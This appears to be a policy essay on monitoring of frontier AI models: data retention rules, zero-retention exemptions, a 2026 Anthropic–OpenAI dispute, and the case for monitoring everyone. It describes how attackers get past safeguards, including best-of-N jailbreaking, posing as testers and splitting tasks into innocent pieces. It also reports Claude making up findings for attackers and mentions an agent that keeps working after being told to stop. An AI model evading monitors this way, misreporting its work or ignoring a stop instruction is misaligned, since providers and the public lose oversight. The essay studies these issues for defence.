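# Should anyone get unmonitored access to a frontier AI system?

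## What a provider can see, and what "unmonitored" means

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and run them on their own computers, and people use them over the internet. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon resell access. A provider is any company that runs a model and serves it to users. The content of an exchange is everything the user sends (questions, instructions, files) and everything the model sends back.

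Providers monitor how people use their models because they want to catch customers who are planning to launch cyberattacks, build weapons or commit fraud. A model that can repair a program, for example, can also help somebody attack one. Monitoring means any check of content or patterns of use, by a machine or a person, to find misuse. Unmonitored access means access with no such checks. But much of what customers send is confidential. Banks hold client records, lawyers hold documents that the law protects from disclosure, and governments hold secrets that no private company may read. Many of these customers want the provider to keep no record of their use, and providers have partly agreed.

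"Private", "zero retention" and "unmonitored" seem similar but mean different things, so they need defining before deciding whether anyone should get unmonitored access. Tracing a single request from the user's machine to the model and back shows how they differ.

### The path of a request

Suppose an analyst at a bank pastes a contract into a program and asks a frontier model to find the risky clauses. Any security software the bank has installed on the analyst's computer can read the text there. The program then encrypts the text and sends it over an HTTPS connection, so anyone who intercepts it on the way can't read it.

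The encryption on a request ends on the provider's machines or, sometimes, a subcontractor's. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that requests to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe pass through Cloudflare, a network company, which decrypts them inside the chosen region. After decryption, the machines that handle the request hold it as readable text.

Some machine has to read a user's message in plain text for an AI system to answer it. In an encrypted messaging service such as Signal, the company's servers pass along scrambled text that only the two phones can unscramble. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the law professors Christakis and Swire (2026) explain that this does not carry over to AI because it relies on the recipient being a person with a device that can decrypt the message. A large model needs more computing power than a phone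 has, so the recipient that needs the plain text is a computer in a data centre.

A classifier can check the text before it reaches the model. Classifiers are programs, often AI models themselves, that label content as harmful or harmless. Another check can run on the answer before the user gets it. Anthropic described using both checks to block a narrow class of harmful information in a 2025 report on its safeguards. These checks run during the exchange and don't require a record of it. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers "offline", after the exchange is over, to find attempts to get around the safeguards. Offline checks need a stored copy of the content.

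When the model processes a request, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on the machine for up to 24 hours so that it doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation for the same long document. OpenAI separates longer-lasting records into two groups. Abuse-monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its rules, may contain prompts, answers and classifiers' labels. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation the user wants to resume later. A customer who gets the abuse logs switched off can still have a lot of content stored as application state.

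Once a record exists, people can read it. At Microsoft, authorised employees may open prompts and answers that the abuse-monitoring system flags or that form part of a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests by number after a team manager approves the access. Courts can also gain access to records. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, for use in a copyright suit by *The New York Times*. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never held their data.

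The answer travels back to the analyst encrypted. If the model searched the web or called an outside service, part of the content has also gone to third parties, who keep it under their own rules. Whatever happens to the content, the provider still knows from the account who pays, how much they use the system, and when.

### Four ways to reach a model

Most people use a consumer app, such as ChatGPT or Claude on a phone. The provider runs the system and normally stores the conversations. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that the company behind every major chatbot could read what its users wrote until May 2026, when Meta introduced a mode that it says it cannot read. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, zero data retention, the strictest privacy setting business customers commonly request, has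 never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans.

Businesses mostly connect their own software to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The bank's contract program does this. The provider deals with the bank's account and may know little about the analyst, or about members of the public if the bank has built a chatbot for its customers. OpenAI therefore makes customers with reduced logging responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

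A business can also buy the same model through a reseller's cloud, which can change who is able to read its content. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres and does the filtering, abuse monitoring and human review itself. It states that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. With Anthropic's Claude models, who processes the data depends on the reseller. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic when a customer buys through Microsoft's Foundry service, but Amazon when the customer buys through Amazon's Bedrock.

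Finally, a user can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own hardware. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that such models spread without oversight, so decision-makers lose track of who uses them and for what. A government agency can get much the same independence with a closed model if the developer installs it on a network with no outside connection. The agency can then see what the provider would normally see.

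### Five questions that define monitoring

Along this path an outsider can intervene at several separate points, and an arrangement can close one of them while leaving the others open. Five questions cover them:

1. Does anything check the content as it passes?
2. Does anyone store it, and if so, who?
3. Does anyone compare requests with one another?
4. May a person read it?
5. Who receives an alert, and can that party act on it?

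Access is unmonitored in the strict sense when the answer is no, or nobody, all five times.

The question about storage has to include the keys, because an encrypted file can't be read without its key. Whether requests can be compared with each other should be a separate question, because some misuse is invisible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each version may look like an odd but innocent question, but the series is recognizable as an attack. Spotting the series is called cross-request detection, and it requires some record of the earlier requests.

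Machine checks should be considered separately from human reading because many confidentiality rules govern which people may see a document. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated customers work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. According to the company, these customers want any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, but they accept software scanning the same text. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, builds on the same distinction and argues that strong safety checks do not require routine human access to content.

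A group of banks that worked with Anthropic drew up its own similar list of questions: who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. The group did not include who gets the alert. A bank has less reason to ask this because it assumes it will hear about trouble on its own premises. For everyone else, it may be the most important question, because an alert is useful only if it reaches someone able and willing to block a reply, suspend an account or call the police.

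The table compares six arrangements on the five questions. One is customer-held logs, where the records are stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and the provider's software scans them there. Another is confidential computing, where data is processed inside sealed hardware that the machine's operator cannot look into, with proof of which software is running.

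| Arrangement | Who checks content as it passes? | Who stores it? | Who compares requests? | Who may read it? | Who gets the alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API logging | The provider's classifiers | The provider or reseller | The provider's software | The provider's reviewers, as a rule after a flag | The provider |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | The provider's classifiers | Nobody, apart from some flagged content and classifier results | Nobody, apart from what stored classifier results reveal | Nobody, apart from some flagged content | The provider |
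| Customer-held logs | The provider's classifiers | The customer | The provider's software | The customer's staff | The customer; under OpenAI's scheme, OpenAI also learns the category and severity |
| Confidential computing, as in Meta's Incognito Chat | Classifiers inside the sealed hardware | Nobody | Nobody at Meta | Nobody, unless the user reports a message | Nobody at Meta |
| Isolated government network | The agency, if it chooses | The agency, if it chooses | The agency, if it chooses | The agency's own staff | The agency |
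| Open-weight model on the user's hardware | The user, if at all | The user, if at all | The user, if at all | The user | Nobody else |

Nothing in the first three rows comes close to being unmonitored in the strict sense. Confidential computing can meet that standard, depending on what software the operator runs inside it. For example, Tinfoil sells AI services on sealed hardware. According to its *Security and Privacy FAQ*, its chat product has safeguards that can report a violation, but its API has none.

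The last two rows show that "unmonitored" is incomplete unless we say by whom. An intelligence agency that logs its staff's every keystroke may watch them far more closely than OpenAI watches any customer, while the provider sees none of their activity. Whether that counts as unmonitored access depends on whether the concern is the individual official or the agency.

### Why zero data retention is still monitored access

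People mistake ZDR for unmonitored access more easily than any other arrangement in the table. Under ZDR the provider keeps no content after it answers a request, but classifiers still run while the request is in progress. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes safety systems that work with ZDR by evaluating each interaction individually. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, on the company's most capable models, says that a temporary ZDR option for some customers changes only the storage and review of data, and that the usage policy, real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

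Microsoft calls its version modified abuse monitoring. For approved customers, Microsoft stops storing content for human review and stops the review itself. AI models may still check prompts and answers in real time. If they detect signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask them to accept human review again.

Providers still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may keep content they flag for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has a person review them, because US law requires the company to report such material. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe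 risk. It may then keep content its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

A ZDR customer can also have content stored without realizing it. Anthropic's ZDR does not cover several features that cannot work without storage, including uploading files, sending large batches of requests and running code on Anthropic's machines. In most cases a ZDR customer can still use these features, and Anthropic then stores the content for as long as the feature's own rules provide.

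ZDR does remove the routine log, and with it most of the provider's ability to compare requests. Software still checks each request as it comes in, and a provider that kept only the classifier labels could still notice that one account set off a classifier forty times in a day, but it could no longer find out what the account had asked. This makes misuse harder to detect. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both built new systems because checks on single requests miss some serious misuse.

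In the newer schemes, the provider's software scans stored records that its staff cannot open. DeepLearning.AI's comparison of the two companies cautions that a promise that employees cannot see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. Software has to decrypt a text before scanning it, wherever the text is stored.

### Refusals, vetting and training on data

Three other practices often come up in the same breath as monitoring, and an exemption from one of them settles nothing about the rest.

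Christakis and Swire describe how developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as a question about how to build a bomb, by fine-tuning it on examples and then on people's ratings of its answers. Because the refusal is part of the model, a copy running offline on a private laptop will still refuse, at least until its owner retrains it, but nobody else will know about the request. A classifier is a separate program that can block an answer the model would have given and can also alert someone to the exchange.

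This matters for exemptions because different users want different restrictions removed. A security researcher who cannot get a model to discuss malicious code wants fewer refusals and blocks, and may not mind if the provider keeps a record. A bank wants fewer strangers reading its documents and does not need a model that will explain how to make a bomb. In its 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic lists access for some users to models whose output the blocking classifiers do not restrict. Those users may still be monitored, and one could well argue that lifting the block is a reason to monitor them more carefully.

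Vetting means checking who customers are, what they do and why they need the model before they get access, while monitoring means checking how they use it afterwards. Anthropic does both for its most restricted models, the Mythos series. Only approved partners can use them, and the partners' content is subject to the same compulsory retention as everyone else's on models of that class. Vetting shouldn't replace monitoring, because someone else may get into an approved customer's account. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials of business customers. Even if the bank in the example passed vetting, the person using its account could have stolen its password.

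A provider that promises not to train on user data, meaning it won't use people's conversations to improve future models, may still store those conversations and look at them for other reasons. Many customers care about this promise more than anything else in the contract, and providers advertise it. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, but it still logs that data by default to monitor for abuse. Similarly, if a Claude user refuses to let Anthropic train on their data, Anthropic keeps it for thirty days instead of five years.

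### Two hard cases

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's scheme for customer-held logs, comes close to making the customer the only party that receives alerts about its own use. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. This is clearly monitored access by the five questions, because software compares requests, somebody stores them, people may read them, and an alert goes out.

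It is also good monitoring against many of the threats a large company faces. If a thief has the company's password, or an employee is using the model to plan a fraud, the security department will want to know and to stop it. The same is true when nobody at the company means any harm but an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, keeps working after someone has told it to stop.

The scheme fails when the wrongdoer is the customer. If a firm's management orders a break-in to a competitor's network, the alert goes to the people who gave the order. The scheme always fails for a one-person company, which has no security department separate from the user. The five questions therefore need the qualification that an alert counts as monitoring a party only if it reaches someone that party does not control. By this standard, if a customer is the only one who reads the alerts about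 itself, its employees are monitored but its management is not.

It would take fairly little to change that. OpenAI's scheme, Private Safety Processing, gives the full alert to the customer and sends OpenAI the category and severity without the content. That is enough for OpenAI to know that something is wrong and decide whether to enforce its rules. An independent auditor with a right to see the alerts would also work, provided the customer could not dismiss the auditor for using that right.

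The other hard case is a classifier that blocks requests but records nothing. Meta's Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, works roughly this way. Classifiers run next to the model inside sealed hardware and can trigger a refusal, which is encrypted before it leaves the hardware so that only the user can read it. Meta's systems outside the hardware never receive the request, the classifier's verdict or the refusal. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says the design also hides the volume of traffic to and from the classifiers, so that nobody at Meta can use it to guess their decisions.

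Under the strict definition this is not unmonitored access, because a filter checks the content as it passes. But the monitoring is limited, since the filter can block a single answer without anyone learning that the question was asked. Christakis and Swire list what such filters miss, whether or not the chats are sealed: ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks, fictional framings that hide a real intent, and harmful requests that build up over many turns. An ordinary provider can find these misses in its logs and improve the classifier, but Meta cannot do that with these chats.

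Repeated attempts are also more likely to succeed when the provider keeps no record of them. Suppose an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each version independently has a one percent chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one of N versions succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 95 percent for 300 versions. If the provider counts blocked requests and suspends the account after ten, the chance on that account falls to about 10 percent. These figures are only an illustration, but the difference between them shows how much counting can help. Meta can still limit repeated attempts to some extent. Christakis and Swire report that users who repeatedly try to bypass the safety layer face a temporary block, which the sealed hardware can impose without showing Meta any content. To do so, the hardware has to store something about the earlier attempts, if only their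 number.

Tinfoil's chat service reveals slightly more. When its safeguards detect a violation, the sealed hardware sends out a flag and the conversation's number, which are attached to the user's account. The content and the type of violation stay inside. Tinfoil therefore learns only whether each conversation was flagged, which is enough to identify accounts with repeated flags without revealing what anyone said.

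## What the leading labs record, and whom they exempt

By default, OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of users' prompts and their models' responses. Both exempt some business customers, but neither exempts users of its consumer apps. In 2026 they disagreed on whether the exemption should cover their most capable models. Anthropic withdrew it in June and had partly restored it by September.

### The ordinary rules

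OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most features of its API. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The 30-day limit does not cover application state, such as stored answers and conversations. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces to its models, stores each answer for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Another interface stores whole conversations until the customer deletes them.

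OpenAI offers two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs but does not change the storage features. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does the same and also overrides any instruction from the customer's software to store an answer. A customer can apply either one to its whole organisation or to a single project, so a bank could exempt the team that handles client files and leave everyone else's requests in the logs. Customers must apply through OpenAI's sales team and get approval beforehand. In its documentation, OpenAI refers to "eligible" customers but does not list the criteria.

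Some companies need an exemption only because of where they want their data stored. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for special abuse-monitoring controls before it will store their content in Japan, Australia or any other region outside the United States.

OpenAI can also take an exemption back. Besides withdrawing it for severe risks, OpenAI can move a customer with ZDR to Private Retention, a milder measure that stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's machines, where no person may read it unless the law requires that. OpenAI must give written notice first, but its documentation does not require it to suspect the customer of anything. The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention.

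Microsoft requires approval for modified abuse monitoring, and Anthropic grants zero data retention (ZDR) by agreement. According to IntuitionLabs' guide for life-science companies, Anthropic turns on ZDR separately for each organisation, and customers can't turn it on themselves in their account settings.

ZDR mostly concerns software that connects to a model directly. Employees who type into a chat window usually leave a record, even at a large company. OpenAI stores ChatGPT Enterprise conversations and lets the customer's administrators manage and delete them, according to its privacy page as quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's enterprise chat product also stored content by default before the 2026 dispute began.

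Consumers have no exemption to apply for. OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that a person's AI account may be among the most personally sensitive they will ever have. But a solo lawyer with a consumer subscription can't get the exemption that a bank can, however sensitive her clients' papers are. A customer's chance of an exemption seems to depend more on which product they buy than on how much they need secrecy.

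The table gives the main rules at the start of December 2026.

| Product | Ordinary retention | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Depends on the user's data settings | None |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | 30 days if the user refuses training, otherwise five years | None |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store content for longer | ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, with OpenAI's approval |
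| Claude for businesses, most models | Depends on the customer's contract and settings | ZDR by agreement |
| Claude for businesses, Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days | Customer-held logs, or temporary ZDR on some models, for eligible customers |

### Anthropic's Covered Models

The last row of the table describes Anthropic's "Covered Models". Anthropic may put a model in this category if its abilities, for example in software engineering, scientific reasoning or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. The 30-day rule then applies on every platform that offers the model.

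By November 2026 there were six Covered Models: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are on general sale, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Every successor to Fable 5 so far has been a Covered Model, but Anthropic's description of the category contains no test score or other measurable threshold, so customers can't work out in advance whether the next model will be one.

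The rule changed nothing for most of Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic was already storing their content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explained in June that the rule affected only organisations that had ZDR. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a briefing from the market-research firm Forrester, describes the rule as overriding those organisations' existing agreements. The agreements still applied to other models, so a bank could keep ZDR and use a weaker model, or accept a 30-day record and use the strongest one.

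Anthropic applied the retention setting to a workspace, a division of a customer's account, so one team could use Fable 5 with retention while others kept ZDR on older models. Customers who bought through Microsoft needed a separate subscription to do this. Retained content stayed with Anthropic if the customer bought Claude directly, or in Amazon's or Google's environment if it bought through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google Cloud.

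### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day the company launched Fable 5. Anthropic said it needed the rule to detect threats across multiple requests, including state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

A day later, news outlets reported that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* cites a Reuters report that Microsoft's lawyers were evaluating the new requirements. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes a concern that employees could inadvertently share customer data and corporate details. Reuters and Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* both took the story from The Verge, so these accounts may all repeat a single report.

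At the same time, Microsoft was advertising Fable 5 to all customers of its Foundry service. The two positions are compatible, since a company can sell a product and let each buyer decide whether the terms suit it. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the model's success, yet its lawyers apparently thought the retention rule was serious enough to delay its own staff's use of the model.

Other customers had more routine objections. Anthropic later reported that the companies it consulted generally understood why keeping records helps security, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model with that requirement. Part of the difficulty was administrative, because a firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify all its customers, update their contracts, and comply with its own rules for storing and auditing the data.

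In August Anthropic published a risk report defending the rule as essential. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the report, in which Anthropic conceded that the decision would be unpopular and carried "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. A company that expects to lose business over a safety measure probably believes in it. This is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but it doesn't show how many attacks a 30-day record would catch.

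About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI declined to follow and reaffirmed that it would offer zero data retention on its frontier models to eligible API customers. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content.

OpenAI accepted Anthropic's main premise that checking one request at a time is not enough. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, and that together the questions might point to an attack. The companies differed over who should hold the record. Under Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed that day, ZDR customers hold it.

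Anthropic moved in the same direction the next day. According to 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic said customers would still have to keep 30 days of data but could keep it in their own cloud. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, added that Anthropic itself would retain none of it and that the option would be available in the autumn. The outlet suggests that OpenAI forced Anthropic to reveal its alternative early. That is plausible for the timing, but the design itself must be older, since Anthropic was already discussing it with more than 100 customers, according to the same report.

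Anthropic formally announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, alongside Fable 5.1. It says it had consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. The Stack described the announcement as a change in who controls the storage. That is more accurate than coverage that treated it as a retreat, such as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, because Anthropic still requires monitoring. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the queue of alerts itself.

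The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and later added Fable 5.2. Anthropic restricts the offer to customers' own internal business applications, although makers of some products built on Claude may pass it on to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. The offer excludes the Mythos models, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

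This stopgap was, for a few months, an exempt tier of the kind Anthropic had abolished in June, and Anthropic decided which companies qualified. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in June that nobody can detect the most sophisticated attacks without a stored record. If that is right, Anthropic gave these companies one of its strongest models without being able to detect such attacks on their accounts. Real-time classifiers still ran, and Anthropic may have judged that large, known companies using the model internally posed little danger. But stolen credentials were among its own reasons for wanting a record, and knowing the customer does not protect against those. Anthropic most likely accepted some extra risk for a limited time to keep these customers.

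The consultancy Convective reports in its buyers' guide, *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, that OpenAI began to introduce Private Safety Processing for API customers on September 22. The system writes encrypted copies of some interactions to the customer's own storage, and the customer must keep them for 30 days. Convective warns that this isn't what most compliance teams expect "zero retention" to mean. The customer's own retention policy now has to cover those copies.

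On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic's system had reached public beta that month. Two days later, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google Cloud. On Amazon's Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. The system did not yet support Microsoft Foundry, though the problem it addresses had reportedly stopped Microsoft's own staff in June.

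Companies apply for the beta through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, which says that completing the form does not guarantee access. When business customers with neither the new system nor the temporary ZDR use a Covered Model, Anthropic or their cloud provider still keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days.

### When Anthropic's staff may read the record

Between June and July 2026 Anthropic rewrote its explanation of who may open this 30-day record, and most of the changes loosened its promises.

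In June Anthropic gave two grounds on which an employee could open a stored conversation: a flag for "potential serious harm" or a written request from the customer. Its July help page began more firmly, stating that by default no staff could read retained conversations. It then allowed human review through "a controlled access path" and gave a flag for "potential harm" as one example, dropping the word "serious". Because the flag was only an example, the page also left room for grounds it did not name.

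In June Anthropic had also said that reviewers' software prevents them from exporting, copying or downloading what they read, but it left this out in July. It also widened the exceptions to deletion. In June it would keep content past 30 days only if the content was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. In July a flag from the automated system was enough. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, so under the July wording a mistaken flag could cause content to be kept that long, instead of 30 days, without anyone opening an investigation.

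The Anthropic page still had the July wording in October. Anthropic updated its separate page on Covered Models in November, but that page uses the older wording for the exception, which refers to a safety investigation or a legal duty. The two pages therefore differ on when Anthropic deletes flagged content.

Anthropic's practice may not have changed. A customer's written request allows access without a flag, so "for example" could be the more accurate wording, and the software may still block copying. But outsiders can rely only on the published wording, which committed Anthropic to less in July than in June.

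Two safeguards stayed the same throughout. Only a small set of approved reviewers may read content, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they cannot alter or suppress. Such a log deters curious employees if someone other than the reviewers checks it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs that show this access, and lets them add their own encryption keys. With these, they can check for themselves whether anyone has read their content, while other customers have to trust Anthropic to check.

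### What the public rules leave out

Under both companies' rules, a flag can determine whether a person reads a conversation and how long the company keeps it. Anthropic does not define "potential harm" in its help pages on retention. OpenAI's documentation refers to content that its classifiers detect as potentially violating its policies, but does not describe what triggers a detection. These pages also do not give the classifiers' error rates or the number of conversations staff open each month or year.

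The error rate matters because serious misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million involve it, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations along with the 90 harmful ones, so about 92 percent of the flagged conversations will be harmless. These numbers are invented, but in such a case Anthropic could truthfully describe flagged content as a rare exception even though most of the people whose content it kept had done nothing wrong. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 100,000, about 10 percent of the flagged conversations would be harmless. A bank deciding whether to accept monitoring would want to know the actual error rate.

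Labs have a good reason to keep the exact criteria secret, since an attacker who knew them could word requests to stay just below the threshold. That reason is much weaker for error rates and review counts. Yearly totals of flags, human reviews and mistaken flags would give an attacker little help and would expose no customer's content.

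## The argument for monitoring everyone, premise by premise

When Anthropic withdrew zero data retention from its strongest models in June 2026, it relied on an argument that anyone who favours universal monitoring needs in some form. The argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models can give serious help to people who mean grave harm.
2. Some of this misuse shows only when people use the model, and some only across many requests.
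3. Finding misuse prevents harm often enough to be worth the cost.
4. Vetting users before they get access cannot replace watching what they do afterwards.
5. People whom a provider stops cannot get equal help from an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

If all five premises are true, providers have a strong reason to monitor every user, including those with good grounds for secrecy. The argument depends on each premise. If models gave attackers little help, there would be little to look for. If providers could recognize every harmful request in isolation, a filter that kept no records would be enough. If detection always came too late, monitoring would reduce people's privacy without protecting anyone. If vetting were reliable, providers could exempt the users who passed it. And if an attacker could download an equally good model, closing the attacker's account would achieve little.

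### Premise 1: serious help with grave harm

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can attack computer networks. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model try to take control of them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. By December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

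*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had gone through threat modelling and a security review. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that nobody had put there on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

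One can object that the test was too easy. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had cautioned in April that its ranges are easier targets than real networks because they lack some security features. So the result does not show that a subscriber could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company's network.

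The missing safeguards matter less to the argument than the missing defenders. Providers monitor partly because refusals and filters sometimes fail, and some candidates for exemption, such as security researchers, want the filters lifted anyway. But a competent security team might notice an intruder well within five hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously, advising that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

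Attacks on real organisations also provide evidence, though most of it comes from one company with an interest in the question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and news media, and breached at least 14. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. It has no comparison group to prove this, but its claims about the models' contribution are fairly modest. It says that none of the attackers depended on a wholly new method, and that the models mostly did laborious work that used to take a team, such as writing tools and sorting stolen data.

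The help was also unreliable, at least in 2025. In the case that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. That was more than a year before the Zero Energy test, and models that finish a hard range every time presumably make fewer such mistakes.

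The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help an expert with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. But Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

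Premise 1 therefore has good support where the harm is large-scale computer crime. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, the premise depends on what current and future models may be able to do and on how bad a single failure would be.

### Premise 2: misuse that shows only in use

The best-known example of misuse that single requests did not reveal is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its members posed as security testers, and their software gave Claude separate tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group's system carried out several operations per second,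 which no human tester could do by hand.

Fraud can be even harder to detect. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a China-based studio was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, about 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed the personas were real. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In another case, a buyer in Moscow used Claude to obtain restricted goods for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. The individual requests were for price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents, which thousands of honest purchasing departments also request.

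Axios reported that OpenAI's product-policy head has said much the same about risks that emerge over several conversations. OpenAI has acted on this by making its safeguards for the Astra models better at taking other conversations into account. It also widened the context that its monitoring systems examine for users it considers high-risk.

Filters on single requests catch some of the most dangerous material. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange related to a grant application for making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Another researcher, who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals, could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. When the harmful content is recognizable, a provider can stop it without a history. A history still helps the provider find out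 who is behind the request. After blocking the chikungunya application, Anthropic investigated and traced it to a platform that served dozens of researchers.

Simple probability explains why a series of requests can reveal what no single request does. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, so a randomly chosen account has a 0.01 percent chance of being one of them. Suppose too that each request carries a clue that is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. Each clue then doubles the odds, and after n clues the odds that the account is malicious are

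(100 / 999,900) × 2ⁿ.

| Independent clues | Chance that the account is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 15 | 77% |

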